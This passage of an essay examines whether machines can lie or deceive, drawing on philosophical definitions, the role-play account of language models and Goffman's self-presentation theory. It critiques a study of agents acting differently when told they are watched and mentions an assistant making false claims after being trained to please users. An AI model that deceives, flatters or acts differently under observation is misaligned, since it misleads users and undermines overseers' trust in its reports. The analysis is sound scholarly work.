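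Castelfranchi and Poggi's definition counts a biological function as a goal, so it covers the butterfly but not the doll. Some machines could be like the butterfly. A company might try many versions of a companion robot and keep the ones people use longest, which might turn out to be the ones people think love them. The design would then survive because it produces that belief, even though nobody at the company intended it to. Sorell and Draper's requirement would exclude this case, which seems more likely than a deliberate plot for products that companies tune on their users' behaviour.

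The two sides also differ over which false belief to look for. Sorell and Draper look for the belief that a robot is a real person or animal, which is rare. Sharkey and Sharkey look for the belief that it has feelings or cares about its owner. The philosopher John Danaher's classification, summarised in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, covers both concerns. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, as when it reports an earthquake in Australia that never happened. It can give signs of an inner state or capacity that it lacks. Or it can hide one that it has, as when its camera keeps recording after it has turned its head away. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, researchers disagree about whether displays of emotion without a matching inner state are deceptive at all. Those who think such displays need not be deceptive say that the robot must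 show them consistently and in suitable situations, and that its design must set the right expectations about what it can do.

Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, argues on practical grounds against making intention a requirement for deception. Outsiders can seldom trace a feature of a digital product to anybody's decision, and much of what the product does comes from algorithms, to which it is hard to ascribe intentions. He gives the example of ChatGPT displaying its answers word by word, as if somebody were typing them, which invites people to treat it as a person. The example is stronger than he suggests, because a language model does produce its text a piece at a time. Users would react the same way whether the display was a trick or an engineer's way of sparing them a wait.

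His term for such effects, "banal deception", covers cases in which people partly cooperate, as when users of a voice assistant supply most of its personality themselves. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which a machine draws social and emotional responses from people who know it is a machine. It adds that these people do not always go along willingly, since they are often unaware of the effect. Neither term distinguishes people who have no false belief about the machine from people who do, such as someone who knows her companion is software but thinks it misses her when she is out.

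### Belief, assertion and aim

Castro (2020), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, revisits the philosopher John Morris's 1976 argument that computers could lie. Morris held that to lie, a person or machine must assert something, believe something that contradicts it, and want the listener to believe the assertion.

Morris thought that a computer in a sense always believes what it asserts, because it strictly follows its program, although he allowed that it could learn to disguise how its announcements relate to its intentions. But an agent of the kind that Sklar and colleagues describe can follow its program and still send a message that contradicts its private store of beliefs. Kneer sees no great obstacle here either, because a machine that can represent a proposition can also represent it as true or false, even if "believes" sounds like too strong a word for this.

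Language models are harder to assess. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. The test is difficult to apply because a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and because models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Suppose a researcher writes in the prompt that the 9:40 train is running late, and the model then tells a traveller that it is on time. The model may be contradicting its belief, may never have adopted that belief, or may have taken the exchange for a story. The premise that models have beliefs therefore looks safer for facts they learned thoroughly in training, such as the capital of France, than for facts a tester has just supplied.

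On a stricter view, a believer must have some internal structure that reflects the proposition, such as a sentence in an inner language. A system could pass Dennett's test without having any such structure that researchers can find. Detecting lies from a network's activity therefore requires more than good predictions of what the model will do.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that a system must meet two requirements to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing something, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, but one trained further to give correct or well-supported answers may meet it. The second is harder to meet. A person caught in a lie loses friends or customers. A user who catches a chatbot in one can close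 the window, which does the company some harm but has no obvious effect on the program. Developers penalise models during training, but they are not the people the model is talking to.

Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a person. If a railway's managers know that a train is cancelled and have their agent announce it as on time, the managers have lied through the agent, whether or not the agent itself can lie. *Chatting with Bots* proposes treating chatbots as "proto-assertors", which do more than produce sentences but less than assert. Something like that seems right for a system whose answers people check, rely on and complain about, but which they cannot hold to those answers. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement rather than an assertion. But on a common account, a speaker makes a statement only if he intends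 the hearer to recognise that he is using the words in their standard sense, so a critic who denies that machines have intentions will also deny that they can make statements.

The remaining condition is the aim to deceive. On the usual view, as Kneer summarises it, acting intentionally requires some kind of desire for the result and some awareness that one is bringing it about. For Morris, it was enough that a programmer can build a bias into a program, which then serves as a recorded wish. Castro finds this philosophically naive, and it is a thin account of wanting. But a bidding program can represent what the buyer believes, predict how each possible message would change that belief, and pick the message that makes the buyer overestimate the lowest acceptable price. The buyer's false belief is then a state that regulates the program's behaviour, which makes it a goal in the functional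 sense that Poggi and colleagues use. If beliefs and goals are understood this way, such a program meets Morris's conditions except perhaps for assertion.

Researchers who study language models usually include an intention to mislead in their definitions of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and counts a model as deceptive when it deliberately hides or invents facts so that someone will adopt or keep a belief that the model takes to be false. It then looks for evidence of the intention and the behaviour separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the temptation to weaken the definition until a system without any of the traditional psychological states can satisfy it. Under a weak enough definition, models do lie, but saying so no longer implies that a model had the truth available and chose against it.

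### Intention as a difference in policy

Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains it with a small game. Player S knows whether it is strong or weak. S defends or retreats, and player T, who sees only this move, decides whether to attack. S's best policy is to defend even when weak, because T does best to attack exactly when S retreats.

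To find out whether S intends to stop T from attacking, the definition compares this policy with an honest one, under which S defends when strong and retreats when weak. Now suppose that T will hold back whatever S does. S would then choose the honest policy. Since the bluff is worth making only for its effect on T's decision, S intends that effect. With φ standing for "S is strong", S deceives T about φ if:

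- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T has a false belief about φ
- S does not believe φ.

This gives a clear sense in which a program can intend something. An experimenter can test for such an intention by fixing the other player's response and seeing whether the program changes its policy. The last condition is looser than the one for lying, because S need not believe that φ is false. S can have no view on φ, so a speaker who is indifferent to the truth can count as a deceiver.

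Because the formal conditions are loose, they can also be met when the agent didn't cause the false belief. Suppose a shop's agent truthfully forecasts rain to sell a traveller an umbrella. She buys it partly because she thinks her station platform has no roof, and the agent knows that it has one. The agent has intentionally caused her decision, she has a false belief that bears on it, and the agent doesn't share that belief. All the conditions hold, though she had the false belief before they met. The same paper describes deceiving in words as intentionally *causing* a false belief, which the formal conditions don't quite capture. The result also depends on which honest policy the analyst picks for comparison, and that choice is easy in a game with two moves but harder for a language model that could have answered a question in thousands of honest ways.

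### Castro's argument that a Turing machine cannot lie

Castro adds a requirement that none of these definitions contains. He argues that a liar must know he is lying, and that no Turing machine can know that it is lying. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer. It reads a symbol on a tape, then writes and moves according to rules based on that symbol and its internal state. Castro extends the conclusion to neural networks with rational-number weights, since these can compute no more than a Turing machine.

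He first describes how one machine could catch another lying. The watching machine records which symbol the other machine read, which symbol it wrote and how it moved. It searches its own rules for one that would have produced the written symbol, and infers what state the other machine must have started in. It then infers the starting state again from a rule that would have produced the movement. If the two states differ, the other machine was following different rules. The watching machine's rules count as the true ones, so it classifies the other machine as lying.

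Castro then lets the machine watch itself. The rules it finds are the ones it has just used, so the two inferred states always agree. The machine can therefore never report that it is lying, and Castro concludes that it cannot lie.

The weak point is the test for lying. It detects that two machines follow different rules, which also happens when they disagree or when one is mistaken. Castro concedes that the same procedure would identify a disagreement. The test never compares what a machine states with what it represents as true. A simple program could store "the train leaves at 9:40", send the message "the train leaves at 10:10", and record that the message contradicts the stored time. It would follow its own rules throughout, just as a human liar presumably obeys the laws of his own psychology. If Castro means that the program would not be conscious of its lie, he may be right, but the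 proof about rules and states doesn't establish it.

### Language models as role-players

A more influential reason for denying that language models lie concerns who, if anyone, is speaking. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a dialogue agent built on a language model is best understood as playing a character, or more precisely as maintaining a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. On their view, there is no speaker behind the characters with beliefs and intentions of its own. The agent therefore cannot literally deceive on purpose or say something false in good faith, though it can play a character who does either.

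An agent can make a false claim without hiding anything, as the game of twenty questions shows. A user asks the agent to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user has the agent generate that last answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The agent claimed to be thinking of a particular object, but it never had one in mind. An agent with a hidden scratchpad could write an object down and stick to it, and models that reason in private before they answer now have such a scratchpad.

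The account still leaves room for the ordinary distinctions between kinds of falsehood, and Shanahan and colleagues propose to draw them by resampling, which means generating the answer to the same prompt many times:

- If the agent is making things up, the answers will differ widely in meaning.
- If it is playing a truthful character but has wrong information in its weights, the answers will hardly vary. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions.
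- If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also be stable, but they will change with what the listener knows.

A hypothetical dishonest car dealer illustrates the last case. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. The agent should mislead A about the age and B about the mileage. An investigator who plays A in one conversation and B in another will get contradictory answers and expose the deception.

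The method is attractive because it needs no access to the inside of the model, but each result has more than one explanation. A deceiver who tells everybody the same lie will look like an agent with wrong information, so the investigator will need other evidence of what the model represents as true. An agent that agrees with whatever each user seems to think will give different people different answers, as the dealer does, but without any plan to mislead them. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models, which have not had the further training by reinforcement that nearly every assistant in use has had. They say that the effect of such training is unclear, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down.

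On the role-play account, an agent can still deceive people. An actor who plays a swindler deceives nobody because the audience knows it is watching a play, but a car buyer doesn't know which character the agent is playing, and may not know that it is playing one. Shanahan and colleagues accept that someone who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role.

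Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play as a remedy for anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human qualities to things that lack them. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini reply in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* that role-play causes this habit in users. A user who gets one correct answer about ants and termites may say that the system "understood" the question. After a few more, the user thinks that it understands insects as an entomologist does, and begins to trust it as one. This is a good objection to role-play as a remedy, since a convincing performance misleads people even when someone has explained it to them. The objection does not address the claim that the model has no beliefs of its own behind the role it plays.

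### What ordinary people call a lie

Most people who deal with machines have never heard of these arguments, and Kneer tested how they use the words. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. Each read a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. On Monday afternoons the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her. A guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but says, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

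Kneer varied two details. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Mary either was in her office, as Ken thought, or had just gone out on errands without his knowing, in which case his statement was true by accident.

When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a man or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said that the man had lied and 64 per cent said that the robot had, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this sample. In every version, about three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Nearly everyone thought that he had deceived the guest when the statement was false, but fewer than 20 per cent thought so when it was true. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the man on a seven-point scale.

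The answers fit the traditional definition fairly well. Most participants thought that a true statement can be a lie and that a lie need not deceive anyone. Like Carson, but unlike Castelfranchi and Poggi, they used "deceived" only for attempts that succeeded. Philosophers have long discussed a servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home", which some regard as a polite code rather than a lie. Ken's sentence is similar, but hardly any participants excused it in this way.

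Kneer concludes that the everyday concept of lying applies to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to people. His figures support a slightly weaker claim. In the accidentally true version, participants were significantly more willing to ascribe an intention to deceive to the man than to the robot, and the 11-point difference in judgments of lying may well be real, though 143 people were too few to establish it. The story also tells the reader what Ken thinks and knows, so the experiment shows only that people will call a robot a liar once they have heard that it believes the opposite of what it says. It did not test whether they would credit a real reception robot with that belief, and its yes-or-no questions gave them no way to answer that the hotel had lied.

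Earlier experiments cited by Kneer suggest that the participants were not just speaking figuratively. When people were given the option of saying that a machine "knew" something, in inverted commas, most declined it. But in another study, people who accepted a machine's painting as art refused to say that the machine had wanted to make a painting. People's willingness to ascribe mental states to machines seems to vary with the situation, and Kneer asks for replications with other stories and with physical robots.

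A later experiment, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, used Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each of the 498 participants read about a robot that either lied about the outside world, hid a capacity it had, or gave signs of a capacity it lacked. They rated hiding a capacity as the most deceptive.

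## Goffman's account of self-presentation, applied to machines

A robot that hides a capacity or feigns an emotion misleads people about itself. The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how people control what others think of them. *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (Goffman, 1959) describes ordinary encounters in the language of the theatre, with performers, audiences and a stage. Researchers have since applied his terms to robots and language models, though he wrote about people who meet face to face.

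### Expressions given and given off

When people meet, they want to know things about one another that they can't observe directly, such as attitudes, competence and trustworthiness, so they rely on signs. Goffman divides these signs into two kinds. The expression a person *gives* consists of words, or substitutes for words, that he openly uses to convey their accepted meaning. The expression he *gives off* is the rest of his behaviour, which others read as a symptom of what he is like because they assume he had some reason for it other than conveying that information. Goffman calls it deceit when a person misleads others through the first kind, and feigning when he does so through the second.

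Since words are easy to control, observers check them against behaviour that seems harder to control. In one of Goffman's examples from Shetland, a crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. She smiled politely when he said he liked them, while watching how quickly he lifted the fork to his mouth. Islanders also looked out of their dark cottages at neighbours coming for tea, and enjoyed seeing them put on a sociable expression just before the door. Some visitors knew they might be watched and put on the expression a long way from the house. An observer who suspects this can look for flaws in the expression itself. Goffman thought the observer would usually keep the advantage, because people are better at seeing through "calculated unintentionality" than at producing it.

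The crofter's wife could learn from how eagerly her guest ate because he did not fully control his appetite. An embodied conversational agent has no such weakness unless someone builds one in. The same program can compute its words and its smile, and its designers can adjust either, so the smile is no better evidence than the words unless the designers have made the face reveal what the agent conceals. The hesitations in the Duplex call worked because people treat hesitation as something a speaker gives off unintentionally. Anyone who checks a machine's words against its manner, as the crofter's wife did with her guest, risks trusting a feature that a designer added to win trust.

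Machines do give off other signs, such as ELIZA's misplaced replies. An investigator can also resample a language model's answers and compare them, which the crofter's wife could not do with her guest. Goffman's observer therefore has an even greater advantage in a laboratory. But a traveller who sees one answer on a screen has much less evidence to judge by than she would with a human clerk.

### Front

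Goffman uses "front" for the standard equipment that defines a situation for the people watching. Part of it is the setting, such as the furniture of a consulting room. The rest, including clothes, age, speech and facial expression, goes with the performer. Goffman calls the features that show the performer's status "appearance" and those that show how he expects to behave in the encounter "manner". Audiences expect appearance and manner to agree, and notice when a high-ranking person is unexpectedly apologetic.

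This part of Goffman's model applies easily to machines. A station's information agent might have a screen in the railway's colours, a figure in uniform and a courteous voice. ELIZA had little more than a manner, but answering with questions, as a psychotherapist does, was enough to define the situation.

A front is generally harder for a person to acquire than for a machine. A human clerk generally has to get the job before he gets the uniform, and a doctor's assured manner usually comes from years of practice. A programmer can give an animated figure any uniform, and a language model can keep the same assured tone whether or not its answer is well founded. A front that is decent evidence of a person's competence may therefore be almost no evidence of a machine's.

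### Why performing is not lying

Goffman calls a performer sincere if he believes in the impression he creates, and cynical if he doesn't believe in it and has no ultimate concern with what his audience believes. Cynics are not always selfish. Goffman mentions doctors who give placebos, and shoe clerks who sell a customer a shoe that fits but tell her it is the size she wants to hear. People can also change from cynical to sincere, or the reverse. The couple who ran Shetland's tourist hotel came from crofting families and at first put on middle-class manners for their guests, but gradually became middle class themselves.

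Sincerity in this sense differs from truthfulness because it concerns the performer's belief in the whole impression rather than the truth of each statement. A nurse may sincerely present herself as competent and still lie to a child by saying the injection won't hurt.

An agent with an explicit store of beliefs could be cynical in a functional sense if its stored beliefs include that it is a program while its face and voice suggest a person. It is harder to call a language model cynical or sincere, because it may have no settled belief about itself to compare with its performance.

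Goffman also questioned the usual contrast between true and false impressions. He argued that when people ask whether a performance is genuine, they often want to know whether the performer had the right to give it. An impostor who treats patients well is still an impostor, and his skill makes him more disturbing because it weakens the link between permission to play a part and the ability to play it. A law graduate can prove that he is one, but there is no formal requirement for being a friend or a music lover, so a person's claim to be one can only be more or less convincing.

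Goffman defined a barefaced lie as one for which there can be unquestionable evidence that the teller knew it was a lie. He pointed out that performers seldom need to risk one, since innuendo, ambiguity and omission can create almost any false impression. He also thought that practically every legitimate occupation conceals practices that don't fit the impression it gives.

People can perform without deceiving anyone. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues call a self-presentation deceptive if its purpose is to create a false impression, and note that deceptive and honest presentations often serve the same goals. Someone who has given to charity for years and wants to seem generous can mention the donations. She is controlling the impression she makes, but that impression is true. Similarly, an agent with a uniform and a courteous voice can perform the part of a railway clerk while giving correct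 train times.

Wanting to make an impression gives people a reason to lie. In *Self-Presentation and Verbal Deception*, Feldman, Forrest and Happ (2002) paired 121 students with strangers for ten-minute conversations. Each of these students received written instructions to seem likable, to seem competent, or simply to get to know the other person. The experimenters secretly filmed the conversations, then showed each student the film and asked the student to list every lie and give a more accurate version of each statement.

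Students who were trying to seem likable reported an average of 2.02 lies, and those trying to seem competent reported 2.37, compared with 0.88 for those with no such goal. The two groups with a goal did not differ significantly in how many lies they told, but students trying to seem competent told more lies about their plans and activities. Both groups told more lies about their feelings than the students without a goal did.

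The count included exaggerations and evasions that the traditional definition of lying would exclude. But students who wanted to seem likable also told more total falsehoods, an average of 1.03 compared with 0.58 for students without a goal. A larger problem is that the students reported their own lies, and some may have deliberately misreported how often they lied. Students with a goal may also have felt that the experimenters had given them permission to lie, although Feldman and colleagues found no sign of this when they questioned the students afterwards.

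The experiment supports a link between self-presentation and lying, but it also shows that people can present themselves without lying. About 40 per cent of the students reported no lies, and even those with no assigned goal presumably cared what a stranger thought of them. A company that asks its engineers for a likable and competent agent sets a goal much like the one in the students' instructions. The shopping assistant made more false claims after it was trained to please its users, which suggests that such a goal can have a similar effect on a machine.

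### Who is performing?

A human performer plays the part, benefits from it and suffers the embarrassment if it fails. A machine's performance divides these roles. Suppose a railway has an information agent called Anna. The traveller deals with the character, but a program produces her words and expressions. The railway chose her name, uniform and manner, and it gains if travellers like her. If a newspaper finds that Anna gives false train times, the railway can rename her overnight, but its own reputation will suffer.

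Whether the railway or the program counts as the performer depends on the purpose of the question. Someone who wants to assign blame should look at the railway, which wrote the part and could have changed it. An engineer who wants to predict what Anna will say next has to study the program. If language models are only role-players, there may be nobody behind the character who could be sincere or cynical about the performance.

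In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, a summary of Goffman's book of the same title, Thompson (2016) explains that for Goffman, teams rather than individuals stage most performances and keep secrets to protect them. The railway's managers and designers fit this description well, but it is less clear that the program belongs to the team. A waiter knows what the cooks want to hide from the customers and could decide to tell them. Anna's program may contain the railway's secrets without representing them as secrets, in which case it is more like the restaurant's menu than its staff.

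Goffman's point about impostors applies to machines whether or not this is settled. The railway can authorise Anna to speak on its behalf, but not to be a human being. A program that passes for a licensed therapist is an impostor even if its advice is excellent, so testing the advice won't expose it.

### Is there a backstage?

Backstage, a performer is out of the audience's sight and can drop the act. A waiter who has been cheerful in the dining room can go into the kitchen and complain about the customers. Performers also prepare backstage, but an actor's dressing room would still be backstage if he only rested there.

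The private reasoning that some language models write before answering is a better candidate for Goffman's backstage than an agent's stored beliefs. Both are hidden from the user, but reasoning is something the model does, while a database only stores information. The reasoning may still have an audience, since developers can read it and may use it in training. Writing differently in private doesn't by itself show that a model has dropped an act.

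Magee, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *The Drama Machine*, built a backstage on purpose. They wanted characters that would change during a story, and combined Goffman's theatre with Sigmund Freud's picture of a divided mind. One language model, the Ego, speaks for the character. A second, the Superego, is invisible to everyone else in the scene and can intervene in three ways:

- It rewrites the Ego's standing instructions.
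- It rewrites what other people say before the Ego receives it.
- It criticises the Ego's draft replies, which the Ego then revises.

In one scene, an interviewer called Sasha questions Jenny, a disappointed woman of fifty. Without a Superego, Jenny starts out bitter and ends up grateful for the chance to share her story. Magee and colleagues often saw this change and attributed it to the model's training to be helpful and harmless. In another version, Jenny has a Superego called Cleo. When Sasha praises Jenny's lemon bars and asks how she took up baking, Cleo tells Jenny that Sasha is looking for weaknesses to exploit. Jenny answers that her baking is none of Sasha's concern, and Sasha eventually leaves.

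A detective story shows more clearly how the hidden exchange affects an audience. Timothy, a young bartender, has found a knife, and Sasha, now a detective, asks him about it. He drafts an indignant reply. The Superego advises him to tone it down and address the substance, so he tells Sasha that he respects what she is doing but knows nothing about the knife. She never sees the draft, and begins to treat him less as a suspect and more as an assistant. The revision changed the impression Timothy gave off and his credibility, though Sasha had learned nothing new about the knife.

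Magee and colleagues compare the exchange between Ego and Superego to a back region where a performer rehearses, and describe Jenny and Cleo as something like a team. The comparison works for rehearsal but not for relaxation, because Cleo is more guarded than Jenny and both stay in character with each other. Commercial models came closest to dropping an act when they refused to play the Superego and warned that they wouldn't continue the role-play. Even then, they responded as the polite, cautious assistant that the companies had trained, which is arguably another role.

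The evidence that a Superego makes better characters is thin, because it comes from one critic's opinion of two stories. Magee and colleagues, who present the work as exploratory, had the language model Claude act as a theatre critic. It scored both characters higher when the Superego was present, from 5 to 7 out of 10 for change in behaviour and from 6 to 8 for introspection. Magee and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed instructions for a single model might have done as well, and that the models may simply have been imitating a century of popular writing about inner voices.

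### Whether a performance can make a friend

Some philosophers have used Goffman to argue that a robot could be a friend. Coggins (2025), in *Friends Are Not “Electric” (Characters)*, calls this "the performance account" and reconstructs it mainly from works by John Danaher and Mark Coeckelbergh. She says that no single author or text contains the whole of it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't see into their friends' minds, so they know their friends only by what they say and do.
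2. Friends sometimes hide their feelings or pretend to have others, for example by laughing at a dull joke, and they remain friends.
3. A friend's outward behaviour therefore need not match an inner state.
4. A robot could behave as a friend does, consistently and coherently.
5. Such a robot would be a friend, and its owner could call it one without holding a false belief.

The argument is right that complete openness is too much to ask, since few friendships would survive if both people announced every thought. But its first premise is about evidence, which doesn't settle what a friend is. Patients also judge doctors largely by their performances, yet Goffman's impostor is still not a doctor. Friendship is a more promising case for the robot than medicine, because a friend doesn't need a licence.

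The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. A friend who feigns interest in one story may care a great deal about the person telling it, but it doesn't follow that someone could feign everything and still be a friend. Suppose a man learns that his closest companion of twenty years was a hired actor who never felt anything for him. He would probably say he had been wrong to think he had a friend, even though the performance was flawless.

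A defender could answer that this performance was inconsistent, because the actor must have behaved differently with the relative who paid him. A robot that had no other way of behaving would never give itself away. But its owner doesn't need to see an inconsistency. Assuming the robot feels nothing, anyone who knows how it works already knows what the man discovered about the actor. The owner may still enjoy its company without believing anything false about it. Goffman's observations don't settle whether to call that friendship, which is then a decision about how to use the word.

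Coggins draws the opposite conclusion from the same sociology. She starts from the idea that people don't perform all the time. Service workers, for example, drop their professional cheerfulness on a break. She then turns to "passing", or hiding a fact about oneself to avoid discrimination, which Goffman discusses in his later book *Stigma*. In her example, a gay man who passes as straight at work comes to trust one colleague and tells them he is gay.

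Coggins argues that he stops playing the character at that moment, because he can't seem straight to someone he has just told. She thinks every friendship begins with a similar step, though the secret may be as small as an unpopular hobby. Friendship requires this step but doesn't always follow from it, since the two may have little in common. A robot can't take the step because it has had no experiences and so has no biography, which makes anything personal it discloses fiction.

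Goffman's work gives this argument doubtful support. Coggins admits that Goffman only implies that friends stop performing. In his introduction, Goffman even describes two friends at lunch who maintain "a reciprocal show of affection, respect, and concern". He doesn't say that the affection is false, but he evidently thought that friends manage impressions too.

A true disclosure doesn't have to end a performance either. The man who comes out to his colleague stops playing one role, but he may choose his words carefully to seem calm, and confiding in someone can itself be a way of appearing open. Coggins doesn't really need the claim that he stops performing, because her argument can rest on the narrower claim that friends must tell each other something true about their lives.

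Even that may not be necessary. Two people who grew up next door to each other may have had nothing to disclose, because each saw the other's life as it happened. The condition would have to be that friends know each other's history, however they learned it.

A robot has a history of a kind. It could truthfully tell its owner that it spent March in a repair shop, or that an update erased their earliest conversations. Coggins would presumably reply that the robot didn't experience these events and risks nothing by telling them. The reply seems fair, but it shows that her case depends on the premise that robots have no experiences. Earlier critics of robot companions argued from that premise without drawing on Goffman. If a machine did have experiences, her argument would give no reason to exclude it.

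Her point about risk is more distinctive. The gay man's disclosure means something to his colleague partly because it could endanger him at work. A robot faces no comparable danger when its owner reacts badly, even if everything it said about its past was true.

Coggins is most persuasive on privacy, where it matters who else is on the team. People confide in friends expecting them to keep it secret, but robots that imitate speech are constantly uploading recordings to their manufacturers. An owner who tells such a robot about her illness may be telling a company as well. Coggins adds that even a robot that kept every secret would do harm, because its friendly manner would lead someone to take a risk for a machine that couldn't appreciate it. That objection applies much less to an owner who knows the robot doesn't care than to one who thinks it does.

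She also suggests why people come to believe that a robot is their friend. Some customers take a waiter's professional warmth for personal affection because they miss the clues that he is at work, and a robot's owner may make a similar mistake. This explanation uses Goffman's account as he intended, to describe how impressions arise and fail. He deliberately left aside the question of which impressions are real, which both sides of the friendship debate need to answer.

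### Agents told that someone is watching

If machines had something like a front stage, they might behave differently there. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, looked for such a difference in 100 debates held in April 2026. In each debate, four agents running on the language model GPT-5.2 discussed for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The agents' instructions differed between debates only in a notice about who was watching, with each of five notices used in 20 debates.

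The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much the ratio rose between the first round and the last. They also measured average message length.

| What the notice told the agents | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
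| You are under the same monitoring (no university named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is auditing you, and no humans are observing | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you, and you are completely isolated | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat monitoring as Goffman's front stage and isolation as his backstage. They conclude that the agents adapt their style to the social situation, and that human observers affect the agents more than an automated observer does. They don't claim that the agents are conscious of being watched.

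The figures don't support a claim this strong. The notices had a statistically significant effect overall (*p* = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons only one pair of conditions differed. The rise was larger in debates that university researchers were supposedly monitoring than in debates where researchers were only an audience. The difference between monitored and isolated agents, which matters most for Goffman's model, was not significant. Neither was any difference between the automated auditor and the other conditions. The paper also describes the auditor's notice inconsistently, since an earlier passage presents it as a reworded version of the backstage condition.

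The order of the results also fits the theory poorly. Goffman's front stage is wherever there is an audience, whether or not the audience is grading the performance. The agents with an audience should therefore have resembled the monitored agents more than the isolated agents did, but the ratio rose least for the agents with an audience.

The type-token ratio is also a problematic measure because it depends on the length of a text. In "The train is late", all four words are different and the ratio is 1. "The train is late and the bus is late" has six different words among nine, so the ratio falls to 0.67, although the speaker's vocabulary is no poorer. Longer texts repeat more words, so a condition with longer messages will tend to have a lower ratio even if the style is identical.

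The agents with an audience wrote the longest messages and had the smallest rise in the ratio, which is the pattern this effect would produce. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo interpret it as two separate responses, in which an audience makes agents write more and monitoring makes them vary their words. But message length and the ratio are not independent, so the pattern can't show that the responses are separate.

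The difference in average length is probably too small to fully explain the gap of about 7 percentage points between the highest and lowest rise in the ratio. The messages written for an audience were only about 3 per cent longer, which would normally lower the ratio by something like 1 per cent. The change in length between the first round and the last matters more, but the paper gives only averages for whole debates. If messages became shorter as the debates went on, that alone would have raised the ratio in every condition, and raised it most where they shrank most. Comparing samples with the same number of words from each round would show whether length explains the rise.

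Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that when four of the conditions were repeated, the average rise matched the first run to one decimal place in three of them and differed by half a point in the fourth. Individual debates varied so much that two independent sets of 20 debates would typically differ by one to two points. Such close agreement suggests that the runs may not have been independent, so the repetition adds little confidence in the results.

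The evidence for an effect on message length is much stronger (*p* < 0.001), although the effect is only about six extra words per message. This suggests that a notice about the audience can slightly change how much a model writes. The change isn't evidence of deception, because the agents took the same range of philosophical positions in every condition, and a person doesn't mislead anyone by speaking more formally in front of an examiner.

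The agents in the isolated condition were not really backstage either. They were given a notice that nobody was recording them, but the researchers recorded every word. A visitor in Goffman's Shetland example could check whether someone was watching from the window, while these agents had only the notice to rely on.

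## What makes an artificial character believable

The people Goffman described already had personalities, pasts and bodies when they began to manage the impressions they made, but the designer of an artificial character has to supply all of these. From the late 1980s, the Oz project worked on this problem for interactive stories, in which an audience member could enter the scene and befriend or annoy the characters. In *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994), Bates, who led the project, defined a believable character as one that provides "the illusion of life" and so lets the audience suspend its disbelief. He took this standard from film, and the phrase comes from Disney animation. Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, two of the studio's most influential animators, wrote that the drawings in their films seem to think, make choices and "act of their own volition". Audiences laugh and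 cry over these drawings even though they know somebody drew them.

### Believability, credibility, realism and intelligence

Bates added that "believable" does not mean honest or reliable. Mateas, a member of the Oz group, noted in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* that many people nevertheless take a "believable agent" to be one that tells the truth. That quality is credibility, which something with no character, such as a railway timetable, can also have. Charlie Chaplin's Tramp is a strong character with very little credibility. *Believable Agents* (Loyall, 1997) quotes Chaplin's explanation that the Tramp would have you believe he is a scientist, a musician, a duke or a polo player. The audience has to recognize these claims as false to get the joke, and making them is part of what makes the Tramp believable as a character.

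Believability is different from realism. The Disney animators Thomas and Johnston thought that if they had drawn realistic deer in *Bambi*, nobody would have believed in them as characters, so they drew what people imagine a deer looks like. Walt Disney confused his animators by asking for more realism and then complaining that the result was not exaggerated enough. One of them concluded that he meant "something that was more convincing".

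A believable character doesn't have to look human. Loyall's best example is the Flying Carpet in Disney's *Aladdin*, which has no eyes, limbs or head but still has evident goals and moods. A believable character doesn't have to be clever either. Intelligence would ruin the character of Elmer Fudd, the hunter in the Warner Brothers cartoons. But he needs ordinary competence, since an audience would soon lose interest in a hunter who couldn't walk across a field or notice that someone was talking to him.

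Oz's aim also differed from Turing's. Mateas pointed out that the conversation programs of the 1990s often competed in a restricted Turing test, where they tried to pass for a person, any person, for a few minutes. An Oz character was supposed to have a strong personality and did not have to fool anybody into thinking it was human. A character can therefore be believable even when everyone knows it is artificial, although a company can also use believability to mislead people, as may have happened in the Duplex call.

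### The requirements

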